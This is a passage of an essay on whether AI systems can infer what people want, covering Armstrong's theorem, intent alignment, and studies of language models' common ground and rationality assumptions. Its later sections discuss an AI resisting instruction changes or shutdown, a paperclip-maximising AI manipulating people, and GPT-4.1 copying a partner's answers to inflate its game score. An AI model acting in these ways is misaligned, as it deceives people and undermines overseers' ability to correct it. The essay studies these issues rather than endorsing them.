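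Armstrong distinguishes two claims that the story might support. The first is that an alien could never learn how humans think, even with unlimited time and perfect rationality. The second is that a clever and well-equipped alien might fail to learn it in a reasonable time. The story supports the second claim better. Armstrong says he isn't sure whether the problem can be solved.

One reader responded that Alice should be very uncertain rather than so confident. Armstrong answered that she might predict human behaviour better than we do, in which case nothing she saw would make her doubt herself. Another reader proposed that she find facts people have a motive to lie about, and check whether their public or private statements are more often true. This seems a good test of honesty about facts, but to apply it to wants, she would have to assume that people who are honest about facts in private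 are also honest about their wants in private. Armstrong pointed out that human psychologists who design such tests start with a human theory of mind.

A third suggestion was to ignore what people say and watch what they spend scarce resources on. But the alien might see people hardly ever taking the many opportunities to make money, and conclude that they don't want to be rich. To avoid this mistake, she would need to know what people fail to notice, what they forget, and what they can't be bothered to do, which is most of what she was trying to find out.

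### Teaching someone what wanting is

The most promising reply came from Steve Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, in the comments on another of Armstrong's essays. He thinks people don't need a special module to understand the ordinary idea of motivation, any more than they need one to understand doorknobs. Someone who hears the word "doorknob" in ten clear cases will notice what they have in common and know what a doorknob is, even though there will be borderline cases.

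In his other example, a new factory worker hears a colleague say, several times a day, that a large machine was "flooping" again as he hits it. The worker gradually notices that a flooping machine usually makes a certain noise, often has a loose belt, and often has a gear out of place. He learns what the word means without a definition. Byrnes suggests that we could teach aliens the same way, with labelled examples of people who want to take a walk, then of people who want to braid their hair or to be accepted. After enough examples, the aliens would form a general idea of wanting. They would have to group things roughly as we do, which is plausible for creatures who live in the same universe, but they wouldn't need motives or biases like ours.

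Byrnes accepts the theorem and takes it to show that there is no best way to fit people into a model with a planner and a reward. This doesn't surprise him, because he doesn't think people are built that way. An ordinary concept of wanting can be useful even if its boundaries are vague.

Armstrong answered that doorknobs exist in the world, whereas goals are our interpretations of what we see. Two people could know every physical fact about the universe and still interpret someone's goals in incompatible ways, with nothing to show which of them was right. Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, relates this to Dennett's intentional stance. People adopt Dennett's stance to predict what someone will do, but Armstrong is interested in finding out what someone wants in order to satisfy it, and predicting people well doesn't guarantee success at that. An AI might predict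 people perfectly and conclude that they are fully rational, so that the host must want his headaches, and Armstrong says this conclusion would not be wrong.

That goes further than the theorem. The theorem shows that behaviour doesn't settle what a person wants, even with a preference for simplicity, but it leaves open whether there is a further fact about what they want. One reader objected that he knows what he wants, so the information must be somewhere in his brain. Armstrong replied that even a perfect simulation of the brain would have to be interpreted. Someone can doubt this reply and still accept everything Armstrong and Mindermann proved.

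The two men may also disagree more about what goals are than about teaching. Armstrong claims that unlabelled observations are not enough, and in another discussion he agreed that an AI could learn the human theory of mind from enough labelled ones. When we tell an alien "this woman wants a walk", we add the kind of information that is missing according to the theorem. The labels are our normative assumptions, given as examples instead of rules. They work only if the alien treats them as labels, and the alien Alice might ignore them as further calm remarks.

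People still disagree about how far such teaching would generalise. An alien who had learned from ordinary cases might do well with walks and hair but badly with situations that no human had labelled. Byrnes expects the alien's concept to match ours except in borderline cases. Armstrong worries about those cases because a powerful AI could change the world so much that many situations would be unlike any of the examples.

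### How much has to be added

The assumptions that an observer adds may be much simpler than the values they pick out. "Everyone in my address book" is a short phrase, but it can pick out hundreds of people. Armstrong and Mindermann show how this might work with goals by imagining that Alice the poker player is a computer program. One version of her code estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above a half, so this Alice wants the money. Another version estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half, so this Alice wants to lose. Both programs call, but anyone who reads the code can tell them apart, as long as the part named "chance of winning" does estimate that.

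Armstrong later turned this into a general rule. If one part of a program gives scores to possible courses of events and another part uses those scores to choose actions, then the scores represent what the program wants. This one-sentence rule would work even if the scoring part ran to millions of lines, but it would fail on badly tangled code and find nothing in a human brain. Armstrong hopes that a longer rule would work for brains, and sees no reason why it should have to be as complicated as human values. Nobody has yet written that rule, and his own story about the alien suggests that we may need to add more than we expect.

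Armstrong also suggests taking the assumptions from people, who already use them successfully. This is why he calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". In the comments on *Figuring out what Alice wants*, a reader objected that the way people interpret each other is as hidden as what they want, and so no easier to extract. Armstrong agreed, though he didn't think either task was hopeless. He still saw an advantage in learning the method of interpretation first, because a machine that had learned how people interpret each other could work out what anyone wanted, rather than knowing only one person's values.

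## What do language models use to work out what people want?

A language model learns to predict how a text continues by training on an enormous amount of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. If a host asks one what to do about his table before his friends arrive, it may well suggest putting the unpaid bills in a drawer, even though it has never eaten dinner, owed money or had visitors. Apes and simpler computer programs can also infer some human goals, but a language model can discuss almost anything a person might want. Its successes and mistakes are useful evidence of how well a system that learns from writing can work out what people want without a human body or upbringing.

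### A record of people explaining each other

Language models learn from writing such as novels, letters and advice columns, in which people say what they want, explain why others acted as they did, and argue about whether it was sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone isn't enough to determine what someone wants, but much of the behaviour described in this writing comes with an interpretation, rather like the labelled examples that Byrnes would give an alien.

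This record can supply a lot of communal common ground, the things that members of a community assume they share. A model that has learned from text by botanists and Baptists has some idea of what botanists mean by "fruit" and why Baptists might pause before eating. But it still has to work out which communities a user belongs to. The people Kingsbury stopped in Boston could hear his accent, while a model may have only a line of text.

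A language model can't get personal common ground from its training text, because personal common ground depends on what two partners have done together. For example, if the good plates in a house are the chipped ones, the host has to tell the model. The model can use that information in a later conversation only if software stores it and adds it to the new conversation.

A model may also fail to use information it has. In *Doing Things with Words* (Lombardi and Lenci, 2025), one character asks another, "Can you open the window?" If only the listener knows that the handle is broken, the speaker is making a request, and the listener should explain the problem. If both know, and each knows that the other does, the speaker is probably asking whether the window still opens. GPT-4o-mini, a small model tested in November 2024, often chose actions that didn't fit what the characters believed. The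 best models have since improved. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they match people on many tests of mindreading, though simple changes to a test can still make them fail.

### Checking what a partner means

Tests like these usually describe the whole situation, but in conversation a model has to find out what its partner knows and means. According to *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Omar Shaikh and colleagues found in 2024 that models did this less than people and tended to presume common ground where people would build it.

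Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) ran a more demanding test in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*. They asked 40 people to solve puzzles with GPT-4.1 by typing messages. In each pair, a Helper could see a pattern of four tiles, and a Worker had to build it from 24 tiles, many of which looked alike. The model was the Helper in half of the pairs and the Worker in the rest. In half of the pairs, the Helper also received pictures of the Worker's progress. After a practice puzzle, each pair did four more with the same tiles in new arrangements, so they had many chances to agree on names for the tiles.

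Pairs solved more puzzles when the Helper could see the Worker's progress, but their accuracy did not improve from one puzzle to the next. In Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's experiment, human pairs soon needed far fewer words for each figure. Human Helpers who could see the puzzle board also used fewer words over time, but GPT-4.1 did not when it was the Helper and could see the board. It kept repeating "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" when "the checkerboard" would have been enough.

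People who can't see a partner's work usually ask and explain more to make up for it, but these pairs of a person and GPT-4.1 did so less. One person asked the model whether she had placed a tile correctly, and it replied that it couldn't see her progress and went on to the next tile without asking what she had done. Another person had to tell it to turn the same tile by 90 degrees in two puzzles in a row. The people did much of the adapting, and some started calling tiles by the code numbers that the model used to move them.

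Poelitz and colleagues had no all-human pairs, so they had to compare their results with older experiments. *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground* (Imai, İnan and colleagues, 2025) directly compares people with models that can process both pictures and text. In the study's game, two players each see three photographs and talk until they have worked out which ones they have in common. Each of three models played 50 three-round games with a copy of itself, and Imai and colleagues compared these with recorded games between people.

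| Players | Average score out of 18 | Words per game | Turns per game | Words per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 16.6 | 338 | 74 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 800 | 15 | 55 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.5 | 428 | 23 | 19 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 12.6 | 806 | 15 | 52 |

People exchanged many short remarks, while the models wrote long descriptions and took few turns. GPT-4.1's score was also misleadingly high. In some rounds the two players' correct answers happened to be identical, so a player could do well by copying the other. GPT-4.1 scored 1.1 points out of six higher in those rounds than in the rest, while people scored less than 0.1 higher. GPT-4.1 had apparently been adjusting its answers to match its partner's.

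When the researchers told GPT-4.1 not to reveal its guesses, most of this advantage disappeared, and more detailed instructions also made its conversations somewhat more like people's. So part of the difference may come from models' default behavior rather than a lack of ability. Imai and colleagues suggest that models learn from millions of picture captions but few long conversations between partners, and that later training rewards them for being agreeable. Longer descriptions also take a model almost no extra effort, whereas people shorten theirs partly to save effort.

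### What the user agreed to

An assistant that works for someone over several months has to remember what they agreed as well as what the user likes. Suppose it offers to decline all future sales pitches without asking, and the user changes the subject. When another pitch arrives some weeks later, the assistant should ask him before declining it, whereas if he had accepted the offer, it should just decline. He may well dislike sales pitches, but he hasn't given it permission to answer them.

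Chen and colleagues wrote 160 scenarios of this kind and used them to make 800 tests. For each scenario, they compared a history in which the user accepted the proposal with one in which he ignored it. An assistant passed only if it both acted in the first case and asked in the second. They tested GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen3.8-Flash, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Flash with various memory systems, and the pass rates ranged from 0 to 23 per cent. Even when given the entire history, no model passed more than 14 per cent of the time.

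Good memory for preferences didn't prevent these mistakes. With the memory system LangMem, Qwen scored 75 per cent on a test of keeping up with users' changing preferences, but only 23 per cent on this test. Storing the proposals could make things worse. In two complete assistants, Hermes and OpenJarvis, at least 86 per cent of the ignored proposals that stayed in memory were recorded as confirmed information or facts about the user.

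In Clark's terms, the assistants recorded the presentation of a proposal but lost track of its acceptance. Chen and colleagues added a separate list of who had proposed what and whether the user had accepted it, along with a check before any important action. With the full history available, this raised DeepSeek-Flash's pass rate from 6 to 56 per cent and Qwen's from 13 to 49, which shows that the models could often respect an agreement when they had a separate record of it.

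These were small, cheap models, and stronger ones may do better. Agreement is also less clear in real conversations than in the tests. In one collection of chats, users gave no response to 24 per cent of an assistant's proposals and accepted another 41 per cent only by implication. A person might also have trouble telling some cases of implied acceptance from no response.

### Advice about marriage and managers

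When users haven't said what they value, a model may rely on what it has learned about people in general. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) looked for bias in the resulting advice. He gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten dilemmas about topics such as arranged marriages and ageing parents. The prompts represented users from ten countries, mostly by naming the country, using its language or both. Two other language models rated the 840 answers from 1 (putting the group first) to 5 (putting the individual first). He then compared the ratings with each country's responses to the World Values Survey.

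On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points, and was 0.82 for India. For Japan, the advice was 0.43 points less individualist than the survey answers, perhaps because the models had learned an old stereotype of the Japanese as devoted to the group. The advice also varied by topic. It strongly favoured personal choice on marriage and women's careers, but was slightly more deferential than the survey answers on challenging a manager.

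The direction of the bias is more convincing than its exact size. Advice about an arranged marriage is not directly comparable to a survey answer about divorce, even when both are rated on the same five-point scale, and the two rating models agreed only moderately. A national average may also be a poor guide to the person asking. For example, a Nigerian woman who asks a chatbot whether to refuse an arranged marriage may be less traditional than most Nigerians.

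### Expecting people to be sensible

Models may also overestimate how rationally people pursue what they want. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested models on predicting people's choices between gambles. A gamble's expected value is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. A 50% chance of $12 has an expected value of $6, which is more than a certain $5, but a cautious person may still take the $5.

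People's real choices in 9,831 such problems had a correlation of only 0.48 with picking the option with the higher expected value. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what people would choose, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with picking that option. GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and two versions of Llama 3 also predicted that people would choose more rationally than they did. Oddly, GPT-4o's predictions about monkeys were closer to human choices than its predictions about humans were.

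The same models were much better at inferring preferences from choices. On the 47 choices from Jern and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's judgments of what each choice revealed had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. When people interpret others' choices, they also tend to assume those choices are sensible, even though they often don't choose sensibly themselves. GPT-4o had apparently learned how people explain each other better than it had learned how they behave. If Armstrong is right that people's wants depend on how people generally interpret them, learning how people explain each other may be more useful.

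A guessing game gives similar evidence. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who expects an average of 50 should pick 33, but if she expects the others to reason the same way, she should pick 22, and so on down to zero. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other 2024 models generally picked lower numbers than people do, except for a small version of Llama. The models adjusted their numbers to the opponents described, but still expected them to reason more than human players do. According to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, the models often lost because they played "too smart".

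More recent models may still follow the same pattern in their own choices. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models which reason before answering maximise expected gains unless instructed otherwise. This doesn't show that they still predict people will do the same.

Models can also infer a preference from choices that barely support it. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B about two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. They said that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, and gave three similar examples. Almost anyone would prefer the 12, whichever currency they liked, so these choices are hardly any evidence of a taste for Tenits. GPT-4o still inferred such a taste every time. The examples also made both models more willing to take a sure payment in Tenits, by about as much as examples in which people preferred 11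 Tenits to 12 Tanas.

However, the prompt also said that people "tend to treat them differently", and a human reader might have taken the examples as a clumsy way of saying that people like Tenits. There were no human participants for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much of the mistake came from poor logic and how much from ordinary cooperation with a speaker.

### A default or a projection?

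In some of these results, models seem to be projecting their own choices onto people. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to take the participants' place and choose for itself, its choices had a correlation of 0.90 with expected value, close to the 0.94 for its predictions of people's choices.

But a model with no preferences to project can still be wrong about people, because it may have a default assumption from its training data about what they are like. A model that had read mostly about Americans might expect everyone to want a career of their own, just as it might expect everyone to drive on the right. GPT-4o may likewise have calculated the expected value in both tasks because textbooks solve such problems that way. The predictions about monkeys show that it could also make predictions without this method.

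The advice to Japanese users fits a default better than simple projection. If the models had only been attributing their own individualism to everyone, they should have attributed it to the Japanese too. Advice is also a poor test of projection, because it can express a model's values without attributing them to the user. A model may correctly predict what a Nigerian family expects of its eldest son and still encourage him to move abroad. Jeripity Venkata suggests that Claude's lean towards autonomy comes partly from the principles Anthropic used to train it. If so, the lean may reflect a value Claude holds more than a mistake about Nigerians. The audit can't separate the two because it didn't test whether the models could predict the survey answers.

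The currency experiment shows influence in the opposite direction, since the models picked up a preference they had attributed to people.

To detect projection, researchers would have to change what a model prefers, give it the same information about a person, and see whether its predictions change. Orhun and Urminsky did something similar with people by altering how much participants liked the options. Models' preferences may be easy to change, because they can depend on which model a system is told it is. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models favoured the technology of whichever company they took to be their own, which depended on the identity they had been given. An experimenter could tell the same model that it was ChatGPT or Claude and check whether it then expected users to prefer that product. The result would also show how far a model has a stable point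 of view to project from.

### What answers don't show about the mechanism

A correct prediction doesn't show how a model reached it. *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI* (van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn, 2025) gives the example of someone who opens a door for a colleague. She may have considered what the colleague wants, or she may open doors for everyone out of habit, and the colleague can't tell which. The chess program Maia, trained on human games, correctly predicts a player's next move about half the time in positions with several sensible options, without representing the player's thoughts.

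Even when models make the same choices as people, they may weigh things differently. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, asked 12 models to choose between a standard version of various products and a better, more expensive one. Every model chose the better version more often when the purchase was described as a treat or in similar terms, just as people do. According to the theory they were testing, people do this because the description makes them care more about quality and less about price. In the ten models where the researchers could measure this, only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and description showed both changes. If a model predicted shoppers' choices from its own, it could be right that describing a purchase as a treat sells more of the expensive version, but wrong about how shoppers respond when the price goes up.

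Researchers can also look inside a model. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes work by Zhu and colleagues (2024), who gave two small models stories about people with false beliefs. Using a simple classifier on the models' internal activity, they could identify both what a character believed and what was true in the story. Changing that activity changed the models' answers, even on tasks the classifier had not been trained on. In later work by Bortoletto and colleagues, larger models represented others' beliefs more reliably, but irrelevant changes in wording disrupted these representations much more than they disrupted representations of what was true.

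Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, found similar distinctions between perspectives in models that process pictures, and improved the models' answers about beliefs by adjusting the components responsible. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) offers suggestive evidence that language models use some of the same internal mechanisms to track beliefs and to work out what speakers mean. This would make sense if both tasks depend on keeping track of what someone else has in mind.

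These experiments are better evidence than answers alone that a model can keep another person's view separate from its own information. But they mostly concern beliefs about where things are, not what someone wants or how much. Stich and Nichols proposed settling the question in people by asking whether we predict others' decisions with the same system we use to make our own. To test this in a model, researchers could find the activity that makes it choose the more expensive jam, alter that activity, and see whether its prediction of what a shopper will buy also changes.

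## Would an AI need human values of its own to understand a person's intentions?

A host who asks a household robot to clear the table wants it to do what he means, and may not care whether it has values of its own. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition of alignment that requires little more than this. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), he wrote that an AI, A, is aligned with a person, H, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He called this property intent alignment on the podcast AXRP (2021).

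In one of Christiano's examples, an assistant buys apples for H, who prefers oranges. She is still aligned with him, because she was trying to get him what he wanted. Learning more about his tastes would make her a better assistant but no more aligned. She should also try to do what he wants when deciding whether to ask which fruit he prefers, by considering how much he cares, how sure she is and how annoying he would find the question.

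Christiano admits the definition is imprecise. Evolution favoured people who had many descendants, but that isn't what people are trying to achieve, so we can't assume an AI is trying to achieve whatever its training rewarded. "What H wants" is even less clear. For example, it's hard to say what the host who keeps opening another bottle on a Tuesday night wants.

### Pointing at a person

Some researchers think intent alignment is easier than giving an AI human values, because the AI's goal only has to refer to what a person wants, without spelling it out. The instruction "Do what the host wants" is just as short for a very fussy host as for one who is easy to please, and nobody has to decide what a good life is before turning the robot on.

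In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, Seth Herd (2024) argues for an even narrower aim. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) Herd's AI would learn what people tend to mean by what they say, and its only motive would be to follow their instructions as they meant them. It wouldn't try to be helpful beyond that, because Herd doesn't want the AI to decide what counts as helpful.

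He compares it to a good employee. If her boss wants to sell more of one model, she won't do it by taking customers away from another. Even if she is certain he wants a holiday, she won't arrange a month's cover for him without asking. Her boss can also tell her to stop, which gives him a chance to correct her mistakes before they do much harm.

### The argument that this saves nothing

The case against this view starts from the same request to clear the table:

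1. A request leaves most of what the person wants unsaid.
2. People fill the gaps from a background they share.
3. That background includes human values.
4. So an AI that can fill the gaps must contain human values.
5. So pointing an AI at a person saves nothing, because the AI needs human values anyway.

Stuart Armstrong reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. A powerful AI can't avoid affecting the world, so we want it to avoid large or dangerous effects, but what counts as large or dangerous depends on what people care about. Suppose an AI notices that its work has slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will alter the planets' orbits within a billion years. If it measures its impact by the mass it displaces, it would count killing everyone as a trivial side effect of restoring the balance. Armstrong thinks an AI that could tell which side effects matter would already have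 almost all of human values.

Requests do leave most things unsaid, as Searle's examples show. But as Clark and Brennan pointed out, a listener only has to understand enough for the purpose at hand. The robot can put the plates by the sink without knowing what the host thinks about marriage. People fill the gaps from common ground, but they ask questions when that isn't enough.

### What fills the gaps at the table

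The background that people share contains much more than values. To clear the host's table, a guest might have to make these decisions:

| What she has to decide | What settles it |
|---|---|
| Whether to take the dirty plates to the kitchen | What people usually mean by "clear the table" |
| Whether to leave the clean glasses | A fact: the visitors are coming to eat, not to play cards |
| Whether to throw away half a loaf | A norm: guests don't throw away a host's food |
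| Which plates to wash by hand | Personal history: he once told her that the chipped ones are the good ones |
| Whether to keep the child's drawing | A belief about what parents treasure |
| Whether to put the bills in a drawer | A belief about how proud he is |

Only the last two depend directly on what someone values. Even then, if he told her last month that he hates people seeing his bills, she can remember that just as she remembers which plates are good.

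But the table includes only choices that a guest would notice. She would never consider clearing the table by tipping everything off the balcony, even though it would be quick and he hasn't forbidden it, because people care about their plates and about whoever is walking below. A robot would have to rule it out too. It could do much of this by following norms, such as not throwing crockery off balconies, but a new situation may have no norm, and then the robot needs to know what the existing norms were protecting. So the shared background does include values, at least as many facts about what people care about.

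Nobody could list all the facts about what people want, and people never get the chance to reveal many of them by their behaviour. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx gives the example of a scorpion in his bedroom. He has never run away from one, but he would rather not have one there, and he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, feels the same. He can infer this because people value many things for the sake of other things. A scorpion threatens health, and nearly everyone wants to be healthy.

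De Font-Reaulx proposes that an AI could use these connections to infer unknown values from known ones. He suggests this formula:

> V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

V(o) is the total value that a person places on an outcome o, and r(o) is the part of that value they place on o for its own sake. Each Impact is how much o changes the value the person can expect from a further outcome, xᵢ. Suppose o is having the bills in a drawer, which the host doesn't value for its own sake. Embarrassment in front of his friends would be worth −10 to him. He thinks it is 80 per cent likely if the bills stay on the table and 5 per cent likely if they are in the drawer. Hiding them improves his expected value from −8 to −0.5, so it is worth 7.5. But if tonight's visitors already know about his debts and he wouldn't mind their seeing the bills, hiding them is worth nothing. A robot that had learned only that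 he likes his bills in a drawer would still put them away.

This explains well how we know what people think of scorpions or of disasters that have never happened. But the calculation has to start with some things a person values for their own sake and how much he values them. To find those, an AI still needs evidence from his behaviour and some assumption about how that behaviour relates to what he wants. De Font-Reaulx also denies that human values are irreducibly complex. His examples show that many values depend on others, but there may still be a long list of basic ones.

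### Knowing a value without holding it

An AI that "contains" human values may only have a model of them, and a model is enough to fill the gaps in a request. To show that the AI must also hold those values, we would need a reason to think that nobody can predict what a person values without valuing the same things.

In *Humans in Funny Suits* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, argues that brains are too complicated for people to understand as they might understand a machine. Instead, people predict each other by making their own brains imitate the other person's, much as simulation theorists think. This fails when the other mind has emotions that one's own lacks. An alien with no sense of humour, for example, could watch the Marx Brothers without understanding why anyone would want to watch them. An AI that could understand people only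 in this way would need something like human emotions.

However, Yudkowsky thinks an AI would have other ways to understand people. In *Sympathetic Minds* (2009), he writes, "You don't need to become your shoes to understand your shoes." He points out that people can't quickly rewire their brains, so they have to understand each other with the brains they have. A computer can model a person separately, using different methods from those it uses to make its own decisions.

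In 2008 he thought it would take scientists lifetimes to work out an unfamiliar mind as complex as a human brain. Language models had a shortcut because they learned from people's explanations of each other. Their success at predicting people is some evidence that an AI can model human values without holding them. It isn't proof, because the models may make these predictions with the same machinery that produces their own choices.

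An AI may need human concepts more than human values. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a woman who wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The only way to the bakery is through an unlocked building, but she doesn't know she can cut through it, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows about this route will wrongly conclude that she prefers fast food.

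Rane and colleagues tested this with simulated walkers in simple mazes, where some squares in the walls were open. One walker didn't know about the openings and could reach her favourite goal in only one maze out of three. A program that inferred only her preferences assigned a high probability to her preferring the other goal. A program that also inferred how she understood the maze got her preference right. When 100 people watched the same walkers, their judgments were closer to the second program's.

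Rane and colleagues conclude that an AI has to share people's concepts before it can share their values. But the successful program represented the walker's mistaken picture of the maze alongside the true one, without adopting her mistake. A robot likewise has to know what "clear" means to the host and whether he has noticed the wet paint on the balcony door, but it can know both as facts about him.

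### Learning the values and acting on them

Building a detailed model of human values and making a robot act on it are separate jobs, and most of the complexity goes into the model. Pointing the robot at one person may therefore still be useful, even if it needs the model anyway. One reply to Armstrong is that an AI might have to watch more videos to learn a more complicated set of norms, but once it had learned them, making it follow them would be no harder.

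This works only if the goal picks out the right part of the model. Suppose engineers tell an AI to find the quickest plan that people would accept. Its model of what people accept will contain some mistakes, and a thorough search for quick plans is likely to find them. The AI may then choose a terrible plan that the model wrongly predicts people would accept.

It may also be unclear which of the host's wants the AI should serve. De Font-Reaulx describes a man who smokes only because he believes it is harmless, and leaves open whether an AI should help him smoke or give him what he would want if he knew the truth. Herd's AI would probably buy the cigarettes if the man told it to, perhaps after warning him.

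Joe Rogero (2025), in *Intent alignment seems incoherent*, doubts that there is a stable position between simple obedience and full alignment with someone's values. Instructions in ordinary language are ambiguous, so an AI has to use its judgment or ask. The answers will be ambiguous too, so it also has to judge when to stop asking. It has to weigh conflicting instructions as the person would, and refuse a request whose result would horrify them. If a disgruntled programmer takes over the channel that carries its instructions, the AI can ignore him only if it has some other way to tell what its real owners want. Rogero thinks an AI that did all this well would in effect be working out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, which AI researchers call their coherent extrapolated volition. He thinks an AI that did it badly would eventually act against them.

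Herd agrees that intent alignment makes little sense over the long term, because people have few long-term intentions. He uses the term to mean only that an AI should follow instructions as people intend them now. Rogero replies that the same problems arise in the short term. But good human assistants also deal with ambiguity and conflicting instructions, and they rarely need to know what their employer would want after years of reflection. Rogero's argument is more worrying for an AI that is much more capable than its owner, who may not notice its mistakes in time to correct them.

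### Gaps that asking can close

If the robot doesn't know what to do with the drawing, it can ask. If it guesses wrong and puts the drawing in the recycling, the host can probably fetch it out. The robot needs to know enough about people to realise that burning the drawing would be worse than recycling it, but it doesn't need to know exactly how much this father loves the picture.

Asking is less useful when an AI must make choices that affect the far future. Armstrong imagines an AI whose actions will determine which of two new AI designs people adopt, when both would lead to a world unlike anything we know. One critic replied that the AI should explain the options and ask, as a well-meaning personal assistant would. If the answer would depend on the order of the questions, the AI could ask its owner how he would like it to ask them.

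This is sensible as long as the owner can understand the options. If he can't imagine the worlds the two designs would produce, his answer may depend mostly on how the AI describes them. The AI would then need its own way to judge which world is better for people, so designing it to follow his intentions would save little work. But an AI with human values might not do much better, because people who hold those values don't know what they imply for such a world either. Herd would rather put off these decisions and let people work out what they want as they go, with the AI's advice.

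In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), Herd says his approach is harder than he had expected, but still probably easier than giving an AI human values. One problem is that an AI whose goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to resist anyone who tries to change its instructions, because it would then not get the coffee. If its main goal is instead to follow the next instruction, it has a reason to resist being switched off. Herd suggests ranking its goals, with shutting down on request first, but calls this a clumsy fix.

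Another problem is that the AI's owner may want something that harms other people. A reader of Herd's essay argued that no list of forbidden requests could cover every case, so the AI would have to use its understanding of human values to weigh the harm to others. Herd agreed that the AI would need to understand those values well to do this.

Suppose the host tells his robot to practise the drums at midnight. The robot may understand that he means it and still refuse for the sake of the neighbours, in which case it is acting on something other than his intentions. Such cases are a good reason to give a robot some values of its own, but they don't show that it needs those values to understand him.

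AI companies already combine these approaches. Herd notes that they train models both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values that Anthropic wants its model Claude to have, and the company uses it in training. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that to show good judgment in new situations, models need to understand the reasons for what the company asks of them.

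### The wish to help

A robot could know exactly what the host wants and do nothing about it. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that cares only about making paperclips but needs people's cooperation to do it. It would learn what they like and how they react, and might find it useful to smile at them, but it would still treat them as machines with buttons to press. People with psychopathic traits show that humans can be similar.

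Some researchers have suggested that concern for others follows naturally from being able to understand them. In 2023 Beren Millidge argued that the brain learns which situations are rewarding and applies this to new situations that it represents similarly. In his view, someone else's happiness resembles one's own, so the brain should find it rewarding too, even if all its built-in rewards are selfish.

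Steve Byrnes disagrees in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024). He accepts that thinking about one's own happiness and thinking about someone else's probably involve some of the same brain cells, but he argues that the brain would learn to tell the two apart. Tofu and feta look alike, yet a person who loves tofu and dislikes the taste of feta soon learns to distinguish them. Her brain should learn just as easily that she feels full when she eats tofu but not when her friend Ahmed does. Similarly, a baby who loves hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one, but the feeling wouldn't last without some further mechanism.

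Byrnes therefore thinks that people care about each other because of specific mechanisms that evolved for the purpose. He doesn't deny that people often imagine what others feel, but this can serve any motive. A torturer may do it to be more effective. One of his readers described winning a game at the last minute and chuckling while vividly imagining the opponent's dismay.

Byrnes relies on everyday examples rather than experiments. Millidge could still be right if something stopped the brain from correcting its first generous mistake, and Byrnes says he would want to know what that was. The argument also concerns brains with built-in drives such as hunger, so it may not apply directly to language models, which learn differently. But the examples of the torturer and the delighted winner show that someone can understand another person's feelings accurately without wanting to help them.

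If Byrnes is right, the human trait an AI most needs, in some form, is the willingness to help. In people, this may include the cooperative motive Tomasello sees even in infants. An AI's reason for helping matters too. A waiter who works only for his wages may serve the host very well but will leave if someone offers him more. An AI that cooperated only for its own gain might stop once it no longer needed people.

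An AI wouldn't necessarily have to feel what a person feels. Eric Schwitzgebel's *Imagining Yourself in Another's Shoes versus Extending Your Concern* (2025) contrasts the familiar advice to imagine yourself in another's place with the ancient Chinese philosopher Mengzi's advice to extend to others the concern you already have for those close to you. An AI with no concern for anyone would have nothing to extend, so its makers would have to give it some concern first.

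Engineers might try to give an AI the simple desire that a person should get what he wants. Yudkowsky asks why people didn't evolve a desire like this towards their relatives, instead of wincing when their relatives are hurt. He answers that a definition of "wanting" would have had to evolve first, whereas brains could already imitate other minds and needed only a small further change to share their feelings. Engineers who aim for intent alignment are trying to build the desire that people didn't evolve, and they still need the definition.
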